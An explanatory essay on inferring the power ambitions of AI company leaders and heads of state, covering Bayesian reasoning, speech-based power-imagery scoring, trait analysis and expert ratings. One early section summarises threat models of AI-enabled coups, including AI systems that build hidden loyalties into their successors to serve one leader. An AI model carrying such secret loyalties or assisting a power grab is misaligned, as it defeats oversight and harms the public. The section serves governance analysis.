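# Inferring the power ambitions of AI company leaders and heads of state from words and conduct

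## What it means to judge someone's motive to concentrate power

At-a-distance assessment means judging a person's psychology from public or captured material, without testing or interviewing them. Political psychologists, historians and intelligence analysts have mostly used it on heads of state, who seldom agree to take personality tests. Employees, board members and journalists now ask similar questions about the people who run companies building advanced AI. The question here is only whether a particular leader wants to concentrate power, meaning to gain control that others can no longer check, share or take back.

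An outsider judging a leader's motive to concentrate power can draw on speeches, interviews, a few private documents made public by leaks or lawsuits, the record of fights over who may overrule whom, and the leader's earlier career. The leader wrote or staged much of this material, often knowing that strangers would read it.

Psychologists use the term "power motive" for a lasting concern with having impact on, control over or prestige among other people. This is much broader than the wish to concentrate power. A head teacher or a surgeon who runs a department may have a strong power motive without ever wanting to escape oversight by school inspectors or the hospital board. Anyone who treats signs of a power motive as signs of a wish to rule without limits will therefore suspect many leaders who have no such wish.

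### Influence, tenure, unchecked control and opportunity

People who argue about a leader's ambitions often mix up four things: wanting influence, wanting to keep one's post, wanting control that nobody can check, and being able to get such control.

Wanting influence means wanting one's decisions to shape what other people do. A senator who wants her bill passed and a founder who wants his product in every office both want influence. They can want enormous influence and still accept that a court may strike down the bill or customers may leave.

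Wanting to keep one's post is more ordinary. Suppose a board tries to dismiss a chief executive and she resists. She may think the directors are wrong, fear the disgrace, or like the job. If she argues her case to the shareholders, loses and leaves, we can infer only that she wanted to stay. If she wins, replaces the directors with people who owe her their seats, and rewrites the bylaws so that no later board can dismiss her, she has moved much closer to control that nobody can check. Even then she might have an innocent reason (perhaps the old directors were incompetent), so a single episode rarely establishes her motive.

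How leaders treat the checks on their power shows whether they want unchecked control, and how much power they hold is a poor guide to this. For example, a prime minister with a huge majority who obeys the courts has a great deal of power that is still checked, while the owner of a small firm who has stripped his board of every function has little power but nobody who can check it.

A person's ability to get unchecked control depends on their position. An outsider can use it to estimate how much harm the person could do with a bad motive, but not to infer whether they have one.

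### Why people ask this about AI company leaders and heads of state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, published the report.

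Even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to run offices, and any of them may refuse. AI systems able to replace these people would remove this check on a leader's power. Forethought's April 2025 report describes three ways someone could then seize power. A head of state could insist that military robots and government systems obey him personally. The head of an AI company could have obedient AI systems build hidden loyalties into their successors, which the armed forces might later buy. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. All three require AI much more capable than what existed when the report came out.

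If this is right, a leader's own wishes matter more than they used to, because carrying them out depends on fewer people. But the list selects people whose positions would give them the opportunity to concentrate power, and it contains no evidence about what any of them wants.

Nathan Labenz, introducing an interview with Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, reported that Davidson does not think anyone at the leading AI companies is explicitly planning such a coup. In April 2025, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-form podcast, that the most likely path begins without a plot. Someone who already has a fair amount of power wants to achieve more, finds that more power helps, and keeps adding to it. This person notices only late in the process that seizing control is possible, and by then has a flattering story available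 about the good it would do.

On Davidson's account, a leader may truthfully deny wanting unchecked control today and still take it in five years, which makes the outsider's task harder. He also argued to 80,000 Hours that people tend not to consider seizing power while they could not possibly succeed, because such thoughts sometimes leak out and harm them. A clean record may therefore mean only that the leader never had the opportunity. Outsiders have to judge both whether a leader wants unchecked control now and whether the leader would take it if it came within reach, but most of the available evidence bears on the first question.

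Davidson's expectations about company heads follow the same division. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of a podcast on AI safety research, he thought it quite likely that chief executives would want somewhat more power, and less likely that one would do something egregious such as building in a secret loyalty. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up" and reached by imagining a couple of uncertain steps at about 40 percent each. Two such steps multiply to 16 percent, and he remarked that his number should perhaps be higher. Because the estimate is for an event in a country, it should not be read as the chance that any given leader has the motive.

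He also told 80,000 Hours that it would be a shame if concern about power grabs turned into finger-pointing, and on AXRP he preferred to talk about "system integrity" and checks and balances. He has a point, since a rule that stops any officeholder from seizing power works without anyone having to judge that person's motives. Still, boards hire and dismiss people, voters choose between candidates, and employees decide whether a request from above looks sinister. Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to seizing power. People will go on judging leaders' motives whatever the rules say, so it is worth knowing how well they can do it.

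### What an outsider can learn from each kind of evidence

| Evidence | What an outsider can in principle learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Stated aims, recurring themes, how the leader talks about courts, boards and rivals | Speechwriters draft them, and the leader picks the audience |
| Interviews | Less polished reasoning, reactions to a challenge | Leaders rehearse, and can avoid hostile interviewers |
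| Private documents | What the leader told allies without expecting strangers to read it | Litigants and leakers choose which pages come out |
| Governance conduct | What the leader gave up or fought for when a check was at stake | Ordinary business or political reasons can explain the same act |
| Career history | How the leader treated checks in earlier posts | Earlier posts offered less to gain |

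Strategic self-presentation, or shaping one's words and visible conduct to control what others infer, affects every row. It probably distorts speeches the most. It distorts governance conduct less, because a leader who gives up a vote for appearances no longer has that vote.

The most revealing evidence would also be in different places for heads of state and company leaders. As Davidson pointed out on AXRP, a president who wants military AI to answer to him can ask for it openly, citing his authority as commander-in-chief. The request would be public, and people would argue about what it meant. A company head already has the strongest systems, but would have to hide any loyalty planted in them from testers and the company's own staff. The most important conduct would then be missing from the public record, and outsiders would have to rely on speeches, interviews and whatever a lawsuit revealed.

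### How far one piece of evidence should move a judgement

The following example and all its numbers are invented. Of 1,000 leaders of comparable organisations, 100 want control that nobody can check. This 10 percent is the base rate, the share of comparable people who have the motive, before we consider any evidence about a particular leader. We call the 100 "ambitious" and the other 900 "unambitious", although many of the 900 want a lot of influence.

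One of the 1,000 leaders gives a speech promising that his organisation's power will belong to all of humanity. Suppose that 90 percent of ambitious leaders would make such a speech, and 80 percent of unambitious ones. That gives 90 ambitious speakers and 720 unambitious ones, so the speech should raise the audience's estimate of the chance that he is ambitious from 10 percent to 90 out of 810, or about 11 percent.

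Suppose instead that the leader uses up months of goodwill to win the right to dismiss the only people who could dismiss him. Half of the ambitious leaders would do this, as would 10 percent of the unambitious ones. That gives 50 ambitious leaders and 90 unambitious ones, so the estimate rises from 10 percent to 50 out of 140, or about 36 percent.

The number that separates the speech from the manoeuvre is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the person has the motive than if they do not. For the speech it is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. For the manoeuvre it is 50 divided by 10, or 5. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A base rate of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

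- speech: 1.125 to 9, which is 1 to 8, or 11.1 percent
- manoeuvre: 5 to 9, or 35.7 percent

(With several pieces of evidence it gets more complicated, because they are seldom independent of one another.)

Even after the manoeuvre, the leader is more likely to be unambitious than ambitious, because the example began with nine times as many unambitious leaders. The estimate depends heavily on this base rate. The same manoeuvre would raise it to only about 5 percent from a base rate of 1 percent, but to 68 percent from a base rate of 30 percent. Nobody can look up the true base rate for the heads of AI companies, because there are few of them and their industry is young. Two careful people can therefore agree about what a leader did and how strongly it suggests ambition, but still disagree about whether the leader is ambitious because they assumed different base rates.

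If a leader had the chance to attempt the manoeuvre and didn't, that is also evidence about their ambition. In the example, 50 ambitious and 810 unambitious leaders never attempt it, so the probability that such a leader is ambitious falls from 10 percent to just under 6 percent.

Economists call a promise like the one in the speech cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. An unambitious leader who means the promise and an ambitious leader who wants to calm people down both make it, so a listener cannot tell them apart by the words. A costly signal is an act that a person with the opposite motive would lose too much by imitating. The clearest examples are acts of restraint, such as giving an independent body the irrevocable power to dismiss the leader. If 5 percent of ambitious leaders and 40 percent of unambitious leaders would do that, the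 estimated probability that a leader who does it is ambitious falls from 10 percent to 1.4 percent.

Whether an act is a real sacrifice can depend on when the leader does it. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that only companies that were never going to misbehave would adopt controls on their own leaders' use of AI. Davidson thought an eventual power-grabber might well accept early controls as a sensible precaution against misuse by staff, since he does not expect such a person to be planning anything yet. That makes adoption more likely, but if leaders who would later grab power and leaders who would not both accept the controls, acceptance is weak evidence of motive, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A leader's demand for a personal exemption would probably reveal more.

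Some acts are also weaker evidence of a motive to concentrate power than they seem. One example is a head of state or chief executive pushing for AI systems that obey him. Forethought points out that obedient systems would serve such people's immediate interests "quite apart from" any intention to seize power later. Many unambitious leaders would therefore push for them too, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

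### Selection into high office

The base rate for a president or the head of a large company has to come from comparable people rather than the general public. Getting to the top usually takes years of competing for promotion, votes or money, and people with little interest in having an impact on others mostly drop out or never start. Those who remain therefore differ from the public before they take office, though holding office may also change them.

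A strong power motive therefore distinguishes leaders from other people much better than it distinguishes them from each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of the leaders who want unchecked control have a strong power motive, and so do 80 percent of those who don't. Finding a strong power motive in a leader then raises the estimated chance that they want unchecked control from 10 percent to 11, the same as the speech did. Evidence about a leader is more useful the more it varies among leaders, and attitudes to being overruled probably vary more than appetite for influence does.

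Selection also favors people who are good at seeming safe, because a candidate who frightens voters or a founder who frightens investors is less likely to get the job. This is another reason to give leaders' reassurances a likelihood ratio near 1.

Davidson has proposed a second filter, between holding high office and seizing power. He told 80,000 Hours that people who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or Machiavellian. He gave this as his opinion and cited no data. It may well be true, but an outsider still could not infer from a leader's unpleasant character that the leader plans a coup. The outsider would also need to know how many equally unpleasant leaders left office when their terms ended.

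## Scoring power imagery in leaders' speeches

A leader who expects suspicion can easily promise restraint in every speech, sincerely or not. David Winter, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, developed a way of reading speeches that does not depend on believing such promises. Trained coders disregard what the leader claims to want and count phrases about one person or group affecting another. Psychologists call these phrases power imagery and take a high count as a sign of a strong power motive. They call this motive implicit because they infer it from the imagery a person uses, not from what the person says about himself.

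### From sentences to a score

The categories came from experiments. Researchers aroused the power motive in one group of people, left a second group alone, and asked both to write short stories about the same pictures. Themes that turned up more often in the aroused group's stories became the scoring categories. In the version that Schultheiss (2013), in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, describes, coders count power imagery whenever someone in the text:

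- acts forcefully
- controls or manipulates other people
- tries to persuade or convince them
- gives help or advice that nobody asked for
- wants to impress people, or cares about fame and prestige
- provokes a strong emotion in others without sharing it

Coders work sentence by sentence. They can score a sentence for more than one motive, but only once for each, according to the short guide by Winter, in *Scoring Motive Imagery in Speeches, News Conferences, and Interviews*. A sentence containing three threats therefore counts as one power image. (In the same pass, coders look for achievement imagery, which concerns excellence, and affiliation imagery, which concerns warm relations with others.)

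Here are three invented sentences and how the categories apply to them:

| Sentence | Power image? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I telephoned every member of the committee until they agreed to back the plan." | Yes | The speaker persuades people |
| "We will send engineers to every flooded town, whether or not its mayor has asked for them." | Yes | The help is unsolicited |
| "The constitution divides power among three branches of government." | No | The word "power" appears, but nobody tries to affect anybody |

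The second sentence counts as power imagery, even though most listeners would hear it as kindness. This is because the power motive is a concern with having impact, and people can have impact by rescuing others as well as by bullying them.

The coder then calculates images per 1,000 words so that long and short speeches can be compared. A 2,400-word speech with 30 images scores 12.5. To judge whether that is high, researchers standardise it against similar speeches by comparable people, on a scale where the group's average is 50 and a score of 60 is one standard deviation above it.

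The choice of comparison group can completely change a speech's standardized score. In *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?*, Winter (2011) reported that Barack Obama's January 2009 inaugural address had 13.78 power images per 1,000 words. Compared with the first inaugural addresses of all presidents since 1901, its standardized score was 70.70, about two standard deviations above average. Obama's speech announcing his candidacy two years earlier had 11.24 images per 1,000 words, not much lower. But Winter compared that speech with the announcements of 21 other candidates, several of whom had very high counts, and its standardized score was 47.19, slightly below average.

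Some of the counts also depend on a speaker's favourite words. John McCain's speech accepting the Republican nomination in 2008 had 17.26 power images per 1,000 words, against about 9 for Obama's acceptance speech, and Winter attributed this largely to McCain's repeated use of "fight". The kind of text matters too. When Suedfeld, Cross and Brcic scored Obama's weekly radio broadcasts, his most frequent imagery was about achievement, not power. Anyone scoring the head of an AI company would therefore need to compare them with other company heads speaking on similar occasions, rather than rely on Winter's standardised scores for presidents.

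Coders have to qualify before they score material for research. Schultheiss gives the usual threshold as more than 85 percent agreement with experts' scores on practice stories. Coders who pass may still agree less with experts on new material, which may be harder to code.

### Power imagery and war

Winter's first study of presidents, Donley and Winter (1970), *Measuring the motives of public officials at a distance*, scored inaugural addresses from 1905 to 1969 for achievement and power, and found the scores closely related to what historians and political scientists thought of each administration. According to Stewart (2009), in *Using Psychological Indicators to Predict Crisis Escalation*, Winter found in 1987 that presidents whose speeches contained more power imagery were moderately more likely to take the country into a war. Winter also found a relationship between power imagery and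 avoiding war. Stewart's explanation is that an opponent who is bluffing sometimes backs down when faced with a forceful president.

Winter's 2011 figures come from a later version of the presidential data. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, power imagery correlated at .55 with entering a war and at .41 with historians' ratings of a president's greatness. It had almost no relationship with the president's share of the vote (−.04). Winter pointed out that a correlation of .41 accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in ratings, which leaves room for many exceptions. The war and greatness results may also overlap, since historians tend to remember wartime presidents as important.

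In the longest series, Winter scored British sovereigns' speeches from 1603 to 1988 and found that power imagery tended to be higher in the year before Britain entered a war. For much of that period, ministers wrote the speech and the monarch read it out, so the scores from those years can hardly reflect the monarch's personality and at most reflect the government's outlook.

Winter also paired nine crises that ended in war with nine similar crises that did not, and scored communications from each. Power imagery was significantly higher in the war crises (F = 18.11, p < .001). When he compared each pair on power imagery minus affiliation imagery, the war crisis scored higher in eight of the nine, and four of those differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was for 1956, when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary but not Poland. The exception was the United States and Japan,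 whose communications scored higher in 1939, when they stayed at peace, than in 1941.

In the July 1914 crisis and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, scores depended heavily on when the messages were sent. On the same difference between power and affiliation, in standardised units, British and German messages combined rose from −8.33 early in the July crisis to +3.33 late in it, while American and Soviet messages fell from +10.67 to −10.50 during the Cuban crisis. The change matched the outcome in both cases, but an analyst who had scored only the early messages would have expected a war over Cuba and a settlement in 1914.

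Two further studies by Winter, which Stewart also summarises, suggest why the scores rise. As a crisis approached its tipping point, people used more power imagery about the opposing side, but not about their own government, even in private messages by people who plainly wanted peace. In those cases the extra imagery came from describing an opponent as threatening, which a person can do out of fear.

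*U.S. Senators' Power Motivation and Their Votes for War versus Peace* (2021) covers seven debates, from the War of 1812 to the 2002 authorisation to invade Iraq. Some of the votes were on cutting off military support rather than starting a war. In all seven debates, the senators who voted for war used more power imagery than those who voted against it. The difference was statistically significant in three debates and highly significant when all seven were combined. The related problem here is that a senator who has already decided to support an invasion has to talk about force to argue for it, so the imagery may reflect that decision just as well as a power motive behind it.

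### The dispute over the paired crises

Jason Quinn and Laurel Stone criticized the paired comparison when they reviewed Winter's book in the journal Inference. (The book uses eight pairs, not nine.) They mainly object that Winter chose crises whose outcomes he already knew, and that in most pairs both crises come from the same conflict. For example, he counts the Munich agreement of 1938 and the American Compromise of 1850 as crises resolved peacefully, although war followed Munich within a year and the Civil War began a decade after the Compromise. The reviewers argue that anyone who traces a war back far enough will find an earlier crisis that did not lead to war, and that the rhetoric in that earlier crisis will usually have been milder.

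They also object to the coding. A coder marked the word "protection" as power imagery in a newspaper report of an 1861 speech by Abraham Lincoln, but Lincoln was discussing tariffs to protect domestic industry. His statement that there was really no crisis did not affect the score.

Winter replies, also in Inference, that coders count themes, not words, that trained people easily reach 90 percent agreement, and that the categories come from experiments rather than intuition. He says the close matching of the crises was deliberate. To explain why one crisis led to war and another did not, he wants pairs that are otherwise alike. He adds that the peaceful crisis did not always come first. The United States went to war with Mexico around the time it settled the Oregon boundary with Britain, the Soviet decisions on Hungary and Poland were simultaneous, and the Bay of Pigs invasion came before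 the missile crisis.

These examples are a good answer to the claim that Winter merely compared an early stage of each conflict with a late one. But hindsight is still a problem, because he knew how every crisis had ended when he picked it. A stricter test would choose the crises and make a prediction for each before anyone knew the result.

Winter's reply also doesn't address how short texts affect the scores. The report of Lincoln's speech in a Massachusetts paper had one power image in 243 words, or 4.11 per 1,000 words. A shorter report in a South Carolina paper had two, or 16.81 per 1,000. Winter took the difference as evidence that the Southern paper had made Lincoln sound more threatening. But one image changes the South Carolina report's rate by more than 8 points, so a single doubtful coding decision could remove most of the difference.

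Predictions about individuals have been harder to judge than results about groups. Winter scored George H. W. Bush as average on power and high on affiliation, and predicted that he would be cooperative and would use force sparingly, unless somebody betrayed him. Bush went to war with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Winter and his co-authors counted this as broadly consistent with the profile, since Bush had previously supported Saddam Hussein. Stewart objected that the profile would have been at least half right whatever Bush did, because staying out would have fit his average power score.

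In 2001 Winter made a more specific forecast about George W. Bush: that he might act aggressively towards states such as Iraq if he listened to his more hawkish advisers. This turned out to be a good forecast, but Stewart wondered how much of it came from the scores and how much from knowing who the advisers were. Obama had a similar profile to Bush at his inauguration, though he had opposed the Iraq war.

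### Coding by machine

Hand coding is slow. Schultheiss estimates that coding one person's set of picture stories takes 20 to 30 minutes, and researchers usually have two people code everything. For 100 participants, that comes to more than 80 hours, not counting training.

Early attempts to automate scoring used word lists, which did worst on power. Schultheiss describes one set whose scores correlated with expert coding at .73 to .87 for achievement but only .41 to .73 for power. He illustrates the difficulty with a story about a captain who is famous for saving a ship's crew. A human coder sees power imagery in both the unrequested rescue and the concern with fame. A word list might catch "famous" but would probably miss the rescue, because none of the words describing it has much to do with power by itself.

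Language models do better because they use the whole sentence. Nilsson and colleagues, in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025), trained models on 85,028 sentences. They then tested the models on new stories and added up the results for each person. Agreement with human coders was .87 for power, where 1 would be perfect. Three new coders reviewed the sentences on which the model and the original coder had strongly disagreed, and sided with the model in 85 percent of cases, so some of the model's apparent errors were probably the original coder's mistakes.

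*Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (Ring, April 2026) tested three models on the 1,358 sentences of Winter's training material, 189 of which human coders had marked as power imagery. The F1 score in the table combines the share of those 189 sentences that a model found with the share of the sentences it labeled as power imagery that were right, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Power sentences found, of 189 | Sentences wrongly marked as power | F1 for power |
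|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-based model | 143 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Automated Motive Coder | 125 | 64 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa-based model (Nilsson and colleagues) | 147 | 83 | 0.70 |

Ring has a stake in this comparison because he and his colleagues built the ELECTRA-based model, which they trained on more than 350,000 coded sentences (Ring, 2026, in *Motivational Computing*). He published the code for the comparison, so other researchers can check it. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* had claimed that the second model's accuracy was comparable to that of expert coders. On Ring's test, that model's power codes correlated with the human ones at only .61, compared with .78 for his own model and .65 for the one by Nilsson and colleagues.

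The weaker result for the last of these is consistent with the .87 that Nilsson and colleagues reported. Ring measured agreement on each sentence, while Nilsson and colleagues measured agreement on each person's total, where wrongly counted and wrongly missed sentences can cancel out.

For judging leaders, the type of text is a bigger problem. The models learned mostly from stories that people wrote about pictures, and the benchmark sentences are of the same kind. Ring warns that all three match human coders less well on political speeches. His own model also has trouble with idiom and metaphor, and politicians use plenty of both. He advises researchers to code part of any new collection by hand and compare the results before they trust a model with the rest. That would be sensible for company keynotes and podcast interviews as well. (Ring compared only these three specialised models, so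 his figures are no guide to how well a large general-purpose model would do.)

### Does the score detect a wish to escape limits?

None of the studies above tests whether leaders who use more power imagery are more likely to remove the limits on their own rule. The researchers compared scores with wars, votes for war, the way crises ended and historians' opinions of a presidency. Those outcomes are different from concentrating power, since a president can take his country to war with the legislature's full approval and still leave office when his term ends.

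The closest anyone came was Stewart's own master's thesis on Zimbabwe in 2007 and 2008, when Robert Mugabe's government was struggling to hold on to power against a strong opposition. Stewart measured violence, including killings, abductions, intimidation and arrests, by the government and its supporters against domestic opponents. He found too few complete speeches by Mugabe to score, so he used 59 columns published under a pen name in a state-run newspaper. Relying on a former information minister, he attributed them to Mugabe's chief spokesman.

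Power imagery in the columns correlated at .60 with the amount of violence in the following four weeks. With two other psychological measures added, Stewart's model accounted for 73 percent of the variation in log-transformed violence. The model did not predict acts of cooperation with the opposition.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 73 percent. The model is based on only 23 four-week periods, and Stewart chose it after trying several measures and lengths of time, which he acknowledges makes a chance fit more likely. It also missed a surge of violence near the beginning. He had planned to test it on events in 2009 as they happened, but the column stopped appearing that February. The coders had passed the usual .85 test, but their agreement on the columns was only moderate (a kappa of .64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The power imagery scores also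 did not correlate significantly with Margaret Hermann's computer-scored "need for power", although psychologists designed both to measure the same thing.

Even if the result holds up, it would mainly help predict when a government is about to become more violent. A spokesman may write more aggressively because he knows what is planned, or because his job is to prepare readers for it. The result would be less useful for identifying, years in advance, which of several leaders would cling to office.

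The scoring rules are another reason for doubt. Coders count any attempt to control somebody, regardless of who makes it or whether the speaker approves. Under the published categories, the invented sentence "The courts will stop any president who breaks the law" contains a power image, because the courts control the president. A leader who spent a whole speech defending judges, inspectors and a free press could therefore score higher than one who spoke fondly about national unity while firing judges.

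Obama's inaugural address scored two standard deviations above the average president's for power imagery, yet he left office when his second term ended in January 2017. That counts against reading a high score as a sign that a leader wishes to rule without limits, though one example can't settle the matter. Winter didn't read the score that way. He predicted from it that Obama would enjoy being president, appeal strongly to many Americans, do well in the rough and tumble of politics, and possibly enter another war. In the same article he wrote that no at-a-distance method existed for measuring authoritarianism, and that he saw very little sign of it in Obama's writings and speeches.

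In a direct test, researchers would score speeches from many leaders' first months in office, include only leaders who later had a realistic chance to weaken a court, a legislature or a term limit, and compare the scores of those who did with the scores of those who didn't. Without such a test, nobody knows how strongly a high score indicates a wish to concentrate power. The likelihood ratio might be 1, in which case the score should not change anyone's estimate.

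Winter notes that achievement motivation predicts success as an entrepreneur but is unrelated to how well presidents perform. Founders may therefore differ from politicians in their typical motives, and a result about presidents might not apply to founders even if it were solid.

### Personal and socialised power

David McClelland, a Harvard psychologist who helped create the picture-story measures, thought the power motive took two forms. Someone with a personalised power motive wants to dominate and outdo others, and enjoys power. Someone with a socialised power motive wants to influence others for the sake of a group, institution or cause, and restrains the impulse. McClelland's evidence included men with high power scores who drank heavily, picked fights or collected showy possessions, and men with equally high scores who joined and ran organisations.

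To tell the two apart, he measured self-restraint by counting how often the word "not" appeared in a person's stories, a measure called activity inhibition. In a 1976 article on managers, he and David Burnham argued that the better ones usually combined a strong power motive with high inhibition, and cared less about being liked.

Winter's count of power images does not distinguish between the personalised and socialised forms of the power motive. Someone who wants to humiliate a rival and someone who wants to vaccinate a province against its governor's wishes both produce power imagery. This helps explain why the score can correlate with presidential greatness as well as with war. An outsider worried about a leader's ambitions would therefore need to know which form the motive takes, and might reasonably worry more about the personalised one.

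Speeches are poor evidence of the difference, however. McClelland's subjects made up stories about pictures and did not know that anyone would count the word "not". A leader addressing the public, often in a speechwriter's words, has a strong incentive to describe his power as a service to others.

Winter also scored his paired crises for responsibility, which covers talk of obligation, moral standards, consequences and concern for other people. There was more of this language in the crises that ended in war than in those that ended peacefully (F = 16.05, p < .001). This is some evidence against taking it as a reassuring sign of restraint.

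McClelland's distinction also concerns what a leader wants power for, but an outsider who fears unchecked control needs to know whether the leader would let others limit it. A leader with a socialised motive might accept a court ruling against him because he respects the institution, or he might decide that his cause is too important to leave to judges. Davidson expects a person who seizes control to have a flattering story about the good it would do, which fits the second response well. A leader who sincerely believes that other people suffer when he is obstructed may be less willing to accept a check than a vainer man who mostly enjoys the title.

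## Trait profiles from interviews, expert ratings and company records

Margaret Hermann, a political scientist at Syracuse University, developed Leadership Trait Analysis, which scores seven traits from a leader's interview answers. She combines two of the scores to predict whether the leader will respect or challenge the limits on their power.

### Hermann's seven traits

Hermann prefers interviews to speeches because aides write speeches, while a leader answering questions has less time to plan and less help with the wording. She asks for at least 50 answers of 100 words or more, spread over different years, topics and audiences. Two or three long podcasts with the head of an AI company could provide enough words, but answers to a couple of friendly hosts would not be varied enough.

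| Trait | What coders look for |
|---|---|
| Belief in one's ability to control events | Verbs that show the leader or the leader's group planning or starting something |
| Need for power | Verbs that show an attempt to gain, keep or restore influence over others |
| Conceptual complexity | Words that allow for degrees and exceptions ("possibly"), against absolute ones ("certainly") |
| Self-confidence | "I", "me" and "my" where the leader starts something, has authority or receives praise |
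| Task focus | Words about getting work done, against words about people's feelings and relationships |
| Distrust of others | Doubt or suspicion about people outside the leader's group |
| In-group bias | Praise for the leader's own group, or stress on its strength and separate identity |

To score need for power, coders examine the verbs that describe what the leader or the leader's group does. They count verbs for much the same behaviour as Winter's power imagery, such as threats, persuasion and unrequested help, but the score is a share of verbs, not a rate per 1,000 words. In the invented answer "We warned the regulator, met its staff and read the draft rules", only "warned" counts, so the score is one in three.

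Suppose that a leader's answers contain 1,000 such verbs, and 310 of them count towards need for power. The score is 0.31. Hermann calls a score high if it is more than one standard deviation above the average of a reference group, and low if it is more than one below. If other heads of government average 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.04, this leader is 1.25 standard deviations above them, which is high. Suppose also that 290 verbs show the leader's side planning or starting something. That gives 0.29 for belief in control, and against an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05 it is low. (All these numbers are invented.)

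Hermann reads the two scores together:

| | Low belief in control | High belief in control |
|---|---|---|
| High need for power | Challenges constraints indirectly, from behind the scenes | Challenges constraints, and does it skilfully |
| Low need for power | Respects constraints and works within them | Challenges constraints openly, with less success |

She would therefore expect the leader in the example to work around constraints quietly. Leaders with moderate scores could challenge or respect constraints, depending on the situation. If the right comparison group were company founders, and they averaged 0.30 on need for power with a standard deviation of 0.05, the leader would be average on that trait and the prediction would no longer follow.

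Challenging constraints is much milder than concentrating power. In a 2005 article, the political scientist Jonathan Keller examined how far domestic opposition held presidents back in foreign crises, using John F. Kennedy as his example of a president who respected constraints and Ronald Reagan as one who challenged them. Reagan still left office when his second term ended, so even a correct prediction from Hermann's table would only slightly raise the chance that a leader wants unchecked control.

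As with power imagery, a leader can score higher on need for power by asking for limits. If an executive says "we warned Congress about the risks and urged it to regulate us", the verbs "warned" and "urged" probably both count towards the score.

Operational code analysis also works from verbs, but it measures a leader's beliefs about politics. Nathan Leites began it in the early 1950s with a study of the Soviet leadership, Alexander George reduced it to ten questions in 1969, and Stephen Walker and colleagues turned the questions into indices that a computer can calculate. To measure how much control a leader believes he has over events, they divide the number of actions he attributes to himself or his own side by the total number he attributes to anyone. A speaker who mentions 240 actions by his own side and 560 by others scores 240 out of 800, or 0.30. A leader with a low score describes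 a world in which other people mostly decide what happens. He might accept this, or he might find it intolerable and want more control, so the index alone reveals little about his ambitions.

### Expert ratings of heads of state

Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, asks scholars who know a country's elections to fill in short personality questionnaires about its candidates. The questionnaires cover ordinary traits, such as agreeableness, and three "dark" ones: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Everybody has the dark traits to some degree, and a high rating is not a diagnosis.

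In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Nai and Emre Toros compared autocratic leaders with other candidates. Experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and higher on the dark traits. But the experts already knew what the autocrats had done, and a scholar who has watched a president jail his opponents is unlikely to rate him as kind and modest. To show that the ratings can be used to predict attacks on courts or rivals, researchers would need ratings made before these leaders had carried out any.

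The raters' own politics matter too. Nai and two colleagues reported that experts rated Donald Trump unusually high on narcissism and unusually low on agreeableness, even compared with candidates in other countries. Trump, by contrast, called himself "a very stable genius" in January 2018 in response to people who questioned his mental fitness. Joshua Wright and Monica Tomlinson examined profiles of Trump and Hillary Clinton in a 2018 article subtitled *Fooled by Your Own Politics*, and argued that people's political views affected how they saw the two candidates' personalities. *Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis* (Birkenmaier and Lechner, 2025) cites the article for the same warning about expert raters, and adds that supporters may see boldness in behaviour that opponents call reckless.

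Researchers can ask experts where they stand on the left–right scale and adjust for it, as Nai does. This helps if left- and right-leaning experts disagree, but it can't correct a mistake that both groups share, for instance because they read the same newspaper profiles. The problem would probably be worse for AI company leaders, since many of the people who know them well have worked for them, compete with them or own shares in their companies.

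### Photographs, press releases and pay

Chief executives rarely fill in personality tests for strangers, and few academics know them well enough to rate them. Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick got around this in *It's All about Me* (2007), a study of 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They looked for traces of narcissism in company records:

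- the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, from no photograph (1 point) to a solo portrait filling more than half a page (4 points)
- how prominently press releases mentioned the chief executive
- how often he said "I" or "me" in interviews
- his pay compared with that of the second-highest-paid executive

The measurements came from each person's second and third years in the job and were compared with what the company did afterwards. Companies led by higher scorers changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme and more volatile results. On average, they performed no better or worse than other companies.

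Later studies supported parts of this. Wolf-Christian Gerstner, Hambrick and colleagues found in 2013 that pharmaceutical companies with high-scoring chief executives adopted biotechnology more aggressively, especially when it was attracting a lot of attention. Charles O'Reilly and colleagues (2014) asked employees of 32 technology companies to rate their chief executives. Among those who had been in the job for a long time, the chief executives rated as more narcissistic had larger pay gaps over their colleagues. This supports using the pay gap as a sign of narcissism, but also suggests that the gap partly reflects the influence a chief executive has built up over the board.

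The pronoun measure did much worse. Angela Carey and colleagues (2015) tested more than 4,800 people and found a correlation of about .02 between narcissism and saying "I", which is effectively zero. An index that includes pronouns might still predict acquisitions because of its other components, but saying "I" often in a podcast is not evidence of narcissism.

The remaining measures suit the AI industry badly. Privately held companies do not have to publish a glossy annual report for shareholders, so there may be no portrait to measure. When there is one, investor relations staff may have chosen a large photograph because the founder's face helps sell shares. Mark Zuckerberg has taken a base salary of one dollar a year since 2013, so a ratio based on salaries would make him look like one of the least narcissistic chief executives in America, regardless of his personality.

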